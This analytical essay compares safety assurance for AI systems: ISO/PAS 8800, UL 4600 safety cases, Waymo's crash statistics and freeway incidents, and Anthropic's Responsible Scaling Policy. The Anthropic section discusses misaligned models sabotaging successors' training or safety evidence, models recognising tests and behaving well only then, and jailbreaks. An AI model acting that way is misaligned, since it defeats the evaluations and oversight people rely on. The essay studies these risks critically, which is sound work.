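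Hawkins sets requirements for the relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness of the data. The stop-sign images came from German roads, but the car was meant for Britain, so the developers had to remove signs that British roads don't have. They also added synthetic images of heavy rain because the dataset had too few.

To be complete, the data must include every viable combination of six features, among them rain, fog, glare and damage to the sign. With three or four values for each feature, there are up to 1,728 combinations. The set of about 52,000 images covers 43 types of sign, so even if the images were spread evenly, there would be less than one image per combination for each type. A pedestrian dataset would also need to vary people's posture, clothing and size, which would add even more combinations.

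People who did not help develop the model should assemble the verification data. Hawkins includes extra images at the extremes, and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as fog and a partly hidden sign in low light. The chosen model meets its target until simulated haze reaches 0.5 on the test's scale. The stated aim is for the network to perform at least as well in fog as a competent human driver, but Hawkins reports no human results for comparison.

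If the pedestrian detector were tested on about 300 people in the car's path and missed none, that would show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 99% of such people. The 40 frames of one person count as one test, because a detector that misses someone in one frame will often miss them in the next. Repeating this for 1,728 combinations of conditions would take more than 500,000 people.

The developers combine these results into an assurance argument that the detector meets its safety requirements. Its top claim might be that the detector is safe enough for this car on city streets at up to 50 km/h. Claims about the requirements, data, training and tests support it, each with its own evidence. ISO's draft of August 2024 lists an annex with a pattern for such arguments, including places for engineers to justify their assumptions, reasoning and evidence. In the example, they would have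 to justify the assumption that the radar fails independently of the camera, since heavy rain might affect both.

**Field monitoring.** Hawkins's example ends before the car goes on sale, but ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on operation. Its headings in the table of contents include field data collection, evaluation of risks found in the field, and periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument. If field reports showed that the car brakes late for people on electric scooters, the carmaker would have to assess the risk and might temporarily limit the car's speed. Engineers could then add scooters to the dataset and retrain the network. The clause also has a heading for validating and approving the system again before it returns to the road.

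*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) illustrates how much work this takes. Researchers from universities and industry set out to demonstrate a complete safety case for a network used in automatic emergency braking for pedestrians. They followed a similar method called AMLAS, and kept the task manageable by using a simulator and a minimal set of driving conditions.

### Why average accuracy is not a safety requirement

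A single requirement, such as 99% accuracy, could not replace all of this, because accuracy gives every missed pedestrian the same weight. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 pedestrians, of whom 9,900 are on the pavement and 100 are in the car's path. A network that finds 9,880 of the first group and 20 of the second is 99% accurate, but it misses 80% of the people the car could hit. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) similarly notes that missing someone in front of the car could be catastrophic, while missing someone on the pavement may hardly matter.

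An average over frames also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. A network that detects pedestrians in 95% of frames might miss each person in two of the 40 frames, which would be harmless. Or it might detect 19 out of 20 people in every frame and never detect the other one. Hawkins's requirement for stop signs has this weakness because it doesn't limit how many of the missed frames may belong to the same sign.

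False alarms add up quickly too. If the network wrongly reports a pedestrian in 1% of frames, it will do so about once every five seconds. The car therefore can't brake on the evidence of one frame, and the requirement has to account for how the rest of the system combines results from successive frames.

Shahbeigi and colleagues deal with this by limiting how long an error may last. Their example is a car that keeps to its lane on a motorway and is allowed to leave the safe area less than once in 100 million hours. From this they derive that the car's estimate of its own position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. They then derive that the network that detects lane markings must find more than 91% of them, and that more than 99.5% of its detections must be real markings.

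The last steps of this derivation are less convincing. A model of how errors build up over 143 frames gives a minimum accuracy of 97.3%, but Shahbeigi and colleagues settle on 88.9%, which allows about four times as many errors. They cite other protections in the car and validation results, and leave the full derivation to later work. They also acknowledge that a low average failure rate offers no protection if a particular input makes the network fail every time, and that developers must then remove the fault and go through the safety process again.

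Hawkins uses a single figure, the mean average precision, with a target of at least 0.90. It combines how many signs the network finds, how many of its detections are correct and how well it locates them. A composite score is useful for comparing models, but a model could offset missed signs by locating the others more precisely. Hawkins therefore requires a justification that the threshold satisfies all three of the original safety requirements, and the safety claim depends more on this justification than on the score.

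### An argument for each project

The pedestrian example also helps explain why ISO considers detailed requirements impossible. The camera is allowed to miss one person in 100 only because the car also has a radar. Without the radar, the limit would be one in 10,000. If ISO had required either figure for all cars, the requirement would have been wrong for one of these two. ISO/PAS 8800 instead specifies what developers have to justify, and developers set the figures in the argument for each project.

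That argument still includes numbers. The table of contents lists clause 8.6 as "The role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments", which implies that developers need both. In the example, developers can test against the 99% target, but only reasoning about the sensors and the roads can show that 99% is the right target and that the test images are representative.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that engineers have already translated the vehicle's acceptable risk into error rates for the AI. According to this critique, the older standards don't make that possible for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask the driver to take over. Before ISO/PAS 8800 appeared, *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) had found that safety cases for individual perception components lacked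 an argument connecting them to the safety of the car, and proposed a template for one. The 2025 criticism seems fair, although it applies at least as much to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which are supposed to supply the error rates.

Simon Burton headed the ISO expert group that was developing ISO/PAS 8800, according to Fraunhofer IKS (2023), the German research institute where he worked. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) write in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* that assurance for autonomous AI systems does not yet reach the level of integrity of conventional safety-critical systems. They propose extensions that "may go some way" to closing the gap.

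*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) builds a safety argument for a car that uses a language model, based on the hazard that the car steers too late. It finds the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for such models. One difficulty is the model's response time. Another is value alignment, meaning whether the model acts on the values its developers intend. ISO/PAS 8800 devotes only a few short sections to this. In the 2024 draft, a section called "Alignment of intention" is at most about a page long and appears in an annex that contains no requirements.

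### The revision

ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026, 14 months after publishing it. The committee first considered another publicly available specification in two parts but abandoned both, including *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, which would have contained general requirements. It is now working on a series of full International Standards, starting with definitions and concepts in *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*. The planned scope is still AI in series production vehicles.

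Two technical reports may help with the missing figures: DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*, both started on 2 June 2026. Like TR 5469, both will be guidance only, so carmakers won't have to use any method the second recommends for measuring a pedestrian detector.

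## UL 4600: safety as an argument about a whole product

A machine learning team that follows ISO/PAS 8800 starts with requirements that other engineers have derived, whereas UL 4600 applies to a whole product that runs without human supervision, such as a driverless car or truck. The developer has to argue in a safety case that the product is acceptably safe in its intended environment, and the standard lists what the argument must address.

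According to UL, UL 4600 sets no pass/fail criteria, unlike a crash test, and no acceptable level of risk. UL also says it doesn't mandate any particular technology, whereas a design rule might require every car to have two brake circuits. Developers have to cover topics such as risk analysis, testing, data integrity, software tools and the product's whole life cycle. They can use ISO 26262 for part of the work, but they don't have to.

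The standard also contains long lists of prompts that remind developers of things they might overlook. The first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), had extensive lists for light road vehicles. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the standard's development with UL, describes it as a set of requirements and "safety lessons learned".

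*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares UL 4600's definitions with those of older car standards. It explains that UL 4600 calls a product safe if the risk that remains after protective measures is acceptable "as defined by the safety case". The developer therefore decides what acceptable means and has to defend that decision. UL 4600 also defines risk more broadly than ISO 26262 does, counting damage to property or the environment and injury to animals as well as injury to people.

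UL published the first edition in April 2020. The second, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022), came out on 15 March 2022 and added, among other changes, a requirement that occupants can get out safely whenever they want. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the third edition, which came out in March 2023 with examples for driverless trucks. That edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), was still the latest on sale in June 2026.

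### A safety case for a driverless shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run five driverless shuttles on a loop between a railway station and a hospital. They will travel at up to 25 km/h in daylight, with nobody on board who can take over. This example has the structure that UL 4600 asks for.

The top claim is that the shuttles are acceptably safe to carry passengers on this loop in these conditions. The company has to define "acceptably safe", and it chooses a limit of one serious injury per 10 million km from all causes combined. The five shuttles together drive 200,000 km a year, so the limit allows one serious injury every 50 years.

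This limit applies to all hazards combined. If the company had instead accepted one injury per 10 million km from each of 20 hazards, the shuttles could injure someone every two and a half years. Koopman and Widen note that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require developers to add up unrelated risks, whereas UL 4600 highly recommends it.

The company then divides the top claim into sub-claims:

1. The shuttle stops for people in its path.
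2. It recognises conditions it can't handle, such as heavy rain, and stops.
3. It can stop anywhere on the loop without creating a new danger.
4. It can still stop if a brake or a sensor fails.
5. Passengers can get out safely at any time.
6. Maintenance staff keep the sensors clean and the brakes working.

Each sub-claim needs evidence. At 25 km/h, the shuttle needs about 12 metres to stop if it brakes gently enough for standing passengers to keep their balance. For the first sub-claim, the company could show that the shuttle detects people more than 12 metres away, including people on crutches and in wheelchairs. It would also have to argue that the people in the tests resemble those who walk near this hospital. For the third, it could survey the loop and show that there is room everywhere to pass a stopped shuttle.

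Three months after the service opens, a shuttle mistakes steam drifting across the road from a hospital vent for an obstacle and stops. A delivery van is parked opposite, so an ambulance behind the shuttle can't get past for four minutes. The shuttle hit nothing and did what its designers intended when it was unsure, but the third sub-claim is false because the survey assumed an empty kerb.

The company could train the shuttle to ignore steam, but steam can hide a pedestrian, so this would weaken the first sub-claim and the team would have to repeat some of its tests. The company could let a remote operator move the shuttle, but it would then need evidence that an operator always responds quickly and that the data connection works on that street. Or it could move the route away from the ambulance entrance, which would make passengers walk another 200 metres.

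The company chooses the new route because it is the easiest option to justify. It rewrites the top claim to cover only the new loop, surveys that loop with vans parked on both sides, and checks whether any other sub-claim assumed an empty kerb. If it argued instead that steam is rare, it would have to show how rare, and why a four-minute delay to an ambulance is acceptable at that rate.

### Safety performance indicators and independent assessment

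The company learned about the parked vans because an ambulance got stuck. UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators so that developers can find such problems earlier. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the limit, the claim has become false or was never true.

For example, the company might claim that its shuttles make an unplanned stop of more than a minute at most once per 1,000 km. That allows about 17 such stops a month. If the shuttles make 40 in one month, that is very unlikely to be chance, and the company has to revise its argument even though nobody has been hurt. The shuttles' punctuality would not be a safety performance indicator, because no safety claim depends on it.

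Counting injuries would be far too slow. Even if the shuttles only just met their target, serious injuries would be 50 years apart on average. To show with 95% confidence that the shuttles meet the target, the company would need about 30 million km without a serious injury, which would take 150 years.

Indicators also matter because testing before release can miss most of the unusual situations on public roads. Koopman and Widen describe a possible "heavy-tailed" distribution of hazards, in which a very large number of hazards are each very rare. If there are 10,000 such hazards and a car meets each one once in 100 million miles, it will meet one of them every 10,000 miles. A million miles of testing will reveal about 100, and fixing them all will reduce the total by only 1%. ISO 21448 allows for later improvements but presumes that the risk is already reasonable at release. UL 4600 accepts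 that developers may still be quite uncertain at release whether the risk is reasonable, so it requires them to learn from operation.

The developer chooses the risk limit, the hazards and the evidence, so someone else should look for what is missing. UL Standards & Engagement says both self-assessment and independent assessment validate conformance to UL 4600. An assessor of the shuttle might have asked whether the surveyors visited the street when the vans were making deliveries. But the standard gives no figure for the assessor to compare with the company's limit of one injury per 10 million km.

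In California, a regulator now does some of this checking. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) finalised rules on 28 April 2026 that Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) describes as a more rigorous framework for permits, safety cases and enforcement. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that permit applicants must submit a "comprehensive description" of their safety case, and that the DMV may consult outside experts when reviewing it. Unlike an assessor hired by the developer, the DMV can refuse a permit. Some commenters objected that the safety case requirement goes further than UL 4600's definition of a safety case, but the DMV rejected the objection, according to Inside Global Tech.

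### Koopman and Widen's case for a new definition

Koopman and Widen argue that existing definitions of safety, including the one in UL 4600, are inadequate for vehicles without drivers. Human drivers do much more than avoid crashes. For example, they notice closed roads, make way for fire engines and decide not to set out in a storm. When a company removes the driver, the product has to do all of this, but the definitions cover only some of it.

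The main example comes from San Francisco, where the fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. Often a car had stopped because it could not safely continue, which lowered its own risk of a crash but delayed firefighters and ambulances. A developer looking for absence of unreasonable risk usually examines each hazard of the vehicle's own behaviour, and could easily count such a stop as a success.

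A second difficulty is that a safety case normally applies to a stated environment, and a driverless car has to recognise by itself when it has left that environment. In an aircraft, the pilot can be responsible for staying out of bad weather. Recognising the change is hard if the unfamiliar feature, such as a construction worker's yellow jacket, was also missing from the training data.

Koopman and Widen are equally critical of using positive risk balance, the car industry's term for lower average harm than human drivers, as the only test. They imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. For example, total deaths might fall from 100 to 50 a year while pedestrian deaths rise from 20 to 40. Average harm falls, but the added deaths are among people who may never ride in the cars. They also consider a car that rolls through stop signs when the junction looks clear.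 Even if this prevented some rear-end collisions, they think most people would regard it as an unreasonable risk, because the car breaks traffic law by design.

They propose that a system is acceptably safe if a safety case shows that it meets all its safety constraints. A constraint is any limit that stakeholders require on risk or on another aspect of the system. Absence of unreasonable risk and positive risk balance can both be constraints, and so can "pull out of the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches". Their definition of risk includes patterns of losses, for example when crashes concentrate in one poor neighbourhood or when a developer fails to stop a growing problem. They also remove the stated environment from the definition of a safety case, so that a developer can't ignore what happens outside that environment.

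The proposal deals well with the blocked fire engine, and such losses can be measured. California now requires companies to report how long a driverless vehicle was stuck in a traffic lane and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). The proposal is less clear about who counts as a stakeholder and what a developer should do when two constraints conflict. A developer who chooses the stakeholders has nearly as much freedom as one who chooses the acceptable risk under UL 4600. Koopman and Widen call their definitions the start of a discussion, and as of June 2026 UL had not issued a new edition that could adopt them.

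### The case for counting crashes

Crash statistics have an advantage over a safety case because they include injuries from hazards nobody thought of. They are also hard to dismiss. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries.

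The comparison uses methods from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues. Their paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, matched the human data to the vehicle types, road types and locations in which Waymo operated. Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, according to WFTV's *Study finds Waymo robotaxis had 68% fewer reported crashes than humans* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles.

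Koopman and Widen are right that an average could hide a transfer of risk to pedestrians, but breaking the average down by type of road user would reveal it. For Waymo, the risk to pedestrians was lower. Its cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, where human drivers would have been in about 93 over the same distance. Injury crashes with cyclists and motorcyclists were also more than 80% lower than for human drivers.

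Delay also causes harm. At Waymo's reported rates, human drivers would have about 310 more injury crashes than Waymo's cars over every 100 million miles. Anyone who wants to keep the cars off the road until they meet every constraint should explain why the wait justifies those extra crashes. Waymo cites a model from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, in which deploying a slightly safer system early could prevent more harm than waiting for a much better one.

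I find this a strong argument for letting the cars drive in the places the data cover.

Comparing Waymo's crash rate with the human average is weaker as a complete definition of safety. Waymo hasn't yet driven enough miles to compare deaths separately. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, and Waymo says nobody has the mileage data to calculate a comparable rate for sober, attentive ones. The figures leave out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, and they can't show whether a car delayed an ambulance. They also combine many software versions, so a fault in the newest one could take a long time to affect them noticeably.

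Waymo says it uses its safety framework and safety case, not this comparison, to decide whether a version is safe enough to release. The framework and safety case aim at absence of unreasonable risk, and Waymo says it uses the crash data to check its decisions afterwards. In effect, the crash rate is a safety performance indicator for the top claim.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Waymo's freeway service shows how a more specific claim can fail while the top-level figure looks excellent. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes six occasions in April 2026 when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learned about closures and responded to them.

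On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. The software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Freeway service began to resume on 25 June.

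Koopman pointed out in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, written that June, that Waymo had also kept operating after quick fixes for flooded roads and stopped school buses, and more incidents followed. He asked why anyone should believe that the next quick fix would work. He wrote in another article the same week that "edge cases are never going away" (quoted in avsafety, *Weekly News*).

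On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Another appeared to try to get around highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. The DMV added a freeway restriction to Waymo's permit on 11 November (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). It told KQED, a public broadcaster, that repeated entries into zones where people were working posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo replied that the Route 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it paused freeway service in its other markets while it evaluated its performance (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

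Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, contrasts the ban with the company's crash figures. The two are compatible, because Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways. Under positive risk balance, the figures therefore support Waymo's claim to be safe on city streets but don't show whether it is safe on freeways. The lack of collisions on Route 101 is little evidence of safety, because even if the three entries were independent and each had a 63% chance of a collision, all three would avoid one about 5% of the time. A defender of the statistical approach could argue that the ban may cause injuries by moving passengers into human-driven cars, but nobody can check this until Waymo has enough freeway miles for a comparison.

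Defining safety as the absence of unreasonable risk gives a clearer answer. A car that enters a construction zone at speed could kill a worker who has no time to move. That risk can be unreasonable before anyone is hurt, and a low crash rate on city streets does not offset it. The DMV's new rules similarly let it act against testing that poses an unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. The definition still doesn't specify how many entries are too many, so someone has to decide, and in this case the regulator did.

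Under UL 4600, the incidents contradict a claim that the cars stay out of closed lanes. An indicator that counted such entries would probably have crossed its limit in April. The first repair dealt with planned closures, but the cars failed in a different way in May, and they entered another closure after the second repair. Waymo would now have to justify a better repair or narrow its top claim to exclude freeways, which is roughly what the DMV's order does. Whether the cars counted as safe in the meantime depends on the limits in Waymo's own safety case.

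Koopman and Widen's definition is the least favourable to Waymo. Staying out of closed lanes and obeying the police are constraints on any driver, and a low average injury rate does not excuse breaking them. The repeated entries also count as a loss pattern that the developer failed to stop, which is close to the reason the DMV gave. But human drivers sometimes enter construction zones too, and a constraint that allowed no entries would be stricter than anything society achieves with people. The second repair may also have helped, since there were 13 listed entries in just over five weeks before it and three reported ones in the 19 weeks after service resumed. However, the rates can't be compared without the freeway mileage for each period.

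The DMV could treat freeways and city streets differently only because of its April rules. Before then, it could suspend or revoke a permit but not restrict one. So in 2023, after cars from Cruise, another robotaxi company, had blocked emergency responders, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary 50% fleet reduction with the company. The freeway restriction on Waymo will stay until Waymo shows that its corrective action is effective.

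## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: from safety levels to arguments about risk

UL 4600 lets a developer choose its own limit on risk and defend it in a safety case. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was more prescriptive at first, with a list of safeguards for each level of model ability, but since February 2026 it has relied mainly on arguments about risk.

### AI Safety Levels, 2023 to 2025

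Under the early versions of the policy, Anthropic tested its models against capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one needed the matching AI Safety Level (ASL), a set of technical and operational safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) was the last version to work this way.

If tests showed that a new model could help someone with an ordinary science degree make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place before releasing it. In 2024 Anthropic planned four layers of protection against misuse at this level: access controls suited to the type of customer, classifiers that screen requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring of completed answers, and a procedure for finding and patching jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Separate security measures protected the model's weights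 from theft.

An ASL is a little like a safety integrity level, because a higher level brings stricter measures. But engineers choose an integrity level based on the hazard in a particular machine, while Anthropic chose the ASL based on what the model could do for anyone who used it.

Version 1.0 also had a safety margin. If a model passed its tests, a model with six times as much effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms) was supposed to be below the threshold too. Since Anthropic tested again after every fourfold increase, no model should have crossed a threshold between tests. But nobody knew how to establish such a margin. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques, and that it had not designed its tests in one domain to do so. Some tests had also left out basic ways of improving a model's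 performance, such as letting it reason step by step, which can make a dangerous model look safe.

Version 2.0 replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement, and the fixed tests with an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. The ability to replicate and adapt without human help no longer triggered stronger safeguards automatically, only more testing. Version 2.1 dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level by the time Anthropic built models at the level below. Under version 2.2, ASL-3 security no longer had to protect the weights from any sophisticated insiders.

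Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some are persuasive. For example, it argued that the danger from biological weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely than a theft to cause this. But the changes left more to the company's judgement just as the judgements were getting harder. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out took more subjective assessments than it would like.

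### The four thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It was still the latest version in early November, when Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) compared it with new evidence about Anthropic's research.

Two of the policy's four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain known weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It crosses the second if it can replace the rare expertise that is now the main obstacle to making novel weapons with potential consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Without the new model, for example in a world with only the best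 AI models of 2023, the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. Because the comparison is with such a world, a new model can cross the threshold even if other recent models are equally helpful.

The threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings depends on how a model is used as well as what it can do. It covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage leading to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". For now, Anthropic thinks this applies mostly inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The same model would pose much less of this risk if people used it only to check homework.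 TR 5469's usage levels similarly distinguish between a neural network inside a safety function and one outside it.

The last threshold concerns research in fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic currently tests only for AI research. A model or a trend can meet the threshold in either of two ways.

One is that its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost "within a factor of 5". If those employees cost $1 billion a year, for example, models that could do all their work for $5 billion would count.

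The other is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two did before. In Anthropic's example, computing grows threefold and algorithms improve threefold in a normal year, which multiplies effective compute by 9. A year at double the pace multiplies it by 81. AI must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

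The pace has to be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest extended pace it has seen without such help. Suppose a shortage of computing cut progress without AI from ninefold to threefold a year, and AI raised it back to ninefold. AI would have doubled the pace, since a ninefold increase is two threefold increases (3 × 3 = 9), but the threshold would not be met because progress would be no faster than before the shortage. Anthropic clarified this in July, reasoning that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That is reasonable if the aim is to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, but it means that AI could account for half of the progress without crossing the threshold.

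### Company plans and industry recommendations

The policy sets out the thresholds in a table with three columns. In shortened form, it reads:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
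| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Apply safeguards of that strength to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument, extended to well-resourced attackers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Report on the models' abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk | A strong argument that AI systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe more likely |
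| Automated research | Log and analyse all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research, and test alignment and safeguards more thoroughly | Strong arguments covering state-backed attackers, the developer's own staff and the models themselves |

To meet the recommendations in the last row, a developer would need controls that restrict even its chief executive and its most privileged engineers. Its security would have to be roughly at the fourth of RAND's five levels and strong enough to withstand the most capable plausible attackers.

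Anthropic says of the recommendations in general that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It expects to keep meeting those for known weapons and for misaligned systems, but does not guarantee it. It states no such expectation for novel weapons. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in practices that reduce risk. The gap between what Anthropic thinks safety requires and what it plans to do is therefore widest for the most capable models.

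In an appendix, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a model like this can also make a strong argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protection is as good as theirs. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless.

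### What a strong argument replaces

Anthropic still uses the name ASL-3 for safeguards now in place. For future models, it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue and which attackers the argument should cover, because it found a list of required controls "overly rigid". ISO gave much the same reason for asking carmakers for an argument about each project. A list of controls written in 2023 could easily have required a type of filter that no longer works and omitted a better one.

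As with UL 4600, the weakness is that somebody has to decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that two developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It thinks the best solution is probably for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and decide which arguments are adequate. Under its own policy, nobody outside the company can reject its argument the way California's DMV can refuse a permit.

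Anthropic makes these arguments in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all models publicly available on a given date and some that Anthropic uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. It has to describe how the models could cause a catastrophe, the evidence about their abilities and behaviour, and the safeguards. It must then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. Anthropic must also report where its practice departed from the previous report and any goals it missed.

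The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is organised much like a safety case, with eight numbered claims. One claim is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that Anthropic has not discovered is "very unlikely". Four sub-claims support it: such misalignment is "unlikely" given experience with earlier models, "somewhat unlikely" given experiments with deliberately bad training, "somewhat unlikely" given a review of the actual training, and "unlikely" given tests of the finished models.

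Four moderately strong pieces of evidence can support a stronger conclusion only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. TR 5469 warns of this problem when several networks vote on an answer. If the models recognised tests and behaved well during them, the test results would be misleading, and the reassuring experience with earlier models might be too. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

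The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This review might catch errors, but an engineer would not count it as independent assessment, because the hazard being assessed is misaligned models.

### Approval and outside review

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report and decide how it should affect development and deployment. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted text, which gives people with relevant knowledge a chance to object. The public version can leave out trade secrets, legally restricted information and details that could help an attacker.

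Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past the automated-research threshold and the report's redactions are so extensive that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The reviewers then receive a nearly complete text. They must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. The Trust can also ask for a review at any time. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read commentator on AI, points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August report, and he thinks it should at least do so next time.

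METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, nevertheless reviewed parts of both 2026 reports. The February report concluded that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion.

Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review of the misalignment section of the August report, or to redact any part of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and METR changed none of its conclusions. Even so, a review that the developer can suppress is worth less to the public than one it can't, because readers would never learn of any unfavourable reviews it suppressed.

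### Residual risk, benefit and marginal risk

Anthropic's policy does not define "safe", but its rules for Risk Reports imply that a model is safe enough to go ahead with if the benefits justify the catastrophic risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, without setting a threshold for deaths or financial damage, and deals separately with laws that set one, such as California's SB 53.

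Anthropic rates risk in words such as "low", and its policy doesn't attach probabilities to them. IEC 61508 has no universal number either, but engineers have to choose one for each system. The lack of a number matters more for catastrophes than for machine accidents because the harm is so much greater. A workshop might tolerate one crushed hand in 1,000 years. If a model had the same yearly chance of causing a pandemic that killed 10 million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths a year, and many people would not call that risk low.

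The August ratings also show how much a rating depends on safeguards working continuously. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's review of the report, notes that Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" and revised its past rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its misuse classifiers that went unnoticed for eleven months. Engineers would include such a gap in the average probability of failure on demand. A relief valve that is jammed for eleven months out of two years will fail on about 46% of demands, even if it works perfectly the rest of the time. The same reasoning applies to any requests that fell into Anthropic's gap.

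Engineers also routinely weigh risk against benefit. The principle of making a risk as low as reasonably practicable takes into account the cost of reducing it further. But the people exposed to a metal press are mostly factory workers, for whom the factory's owner is responsible. A catastrophe caused by an AI model could kill people who never used it, in countries where Anthropic has no customers. The policy requires Anthropic to explain why the benefits justify the risk, but Anthropic makes that judgment itself.

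Anthropic's policy departs most from the engineering standards by considering marginal risk, which lets the company argue that the risk from its own models matters less because other companies' models would pose similar risks anyway. Suppose five companies offer models that are equally useful to a terrorist, who needs only one. If one company withdrew its model, the terrorist would use another, so each company could truthfully say that its marginal risk was close to zero. The total risk could still be high, and it would fall only if all five acted.

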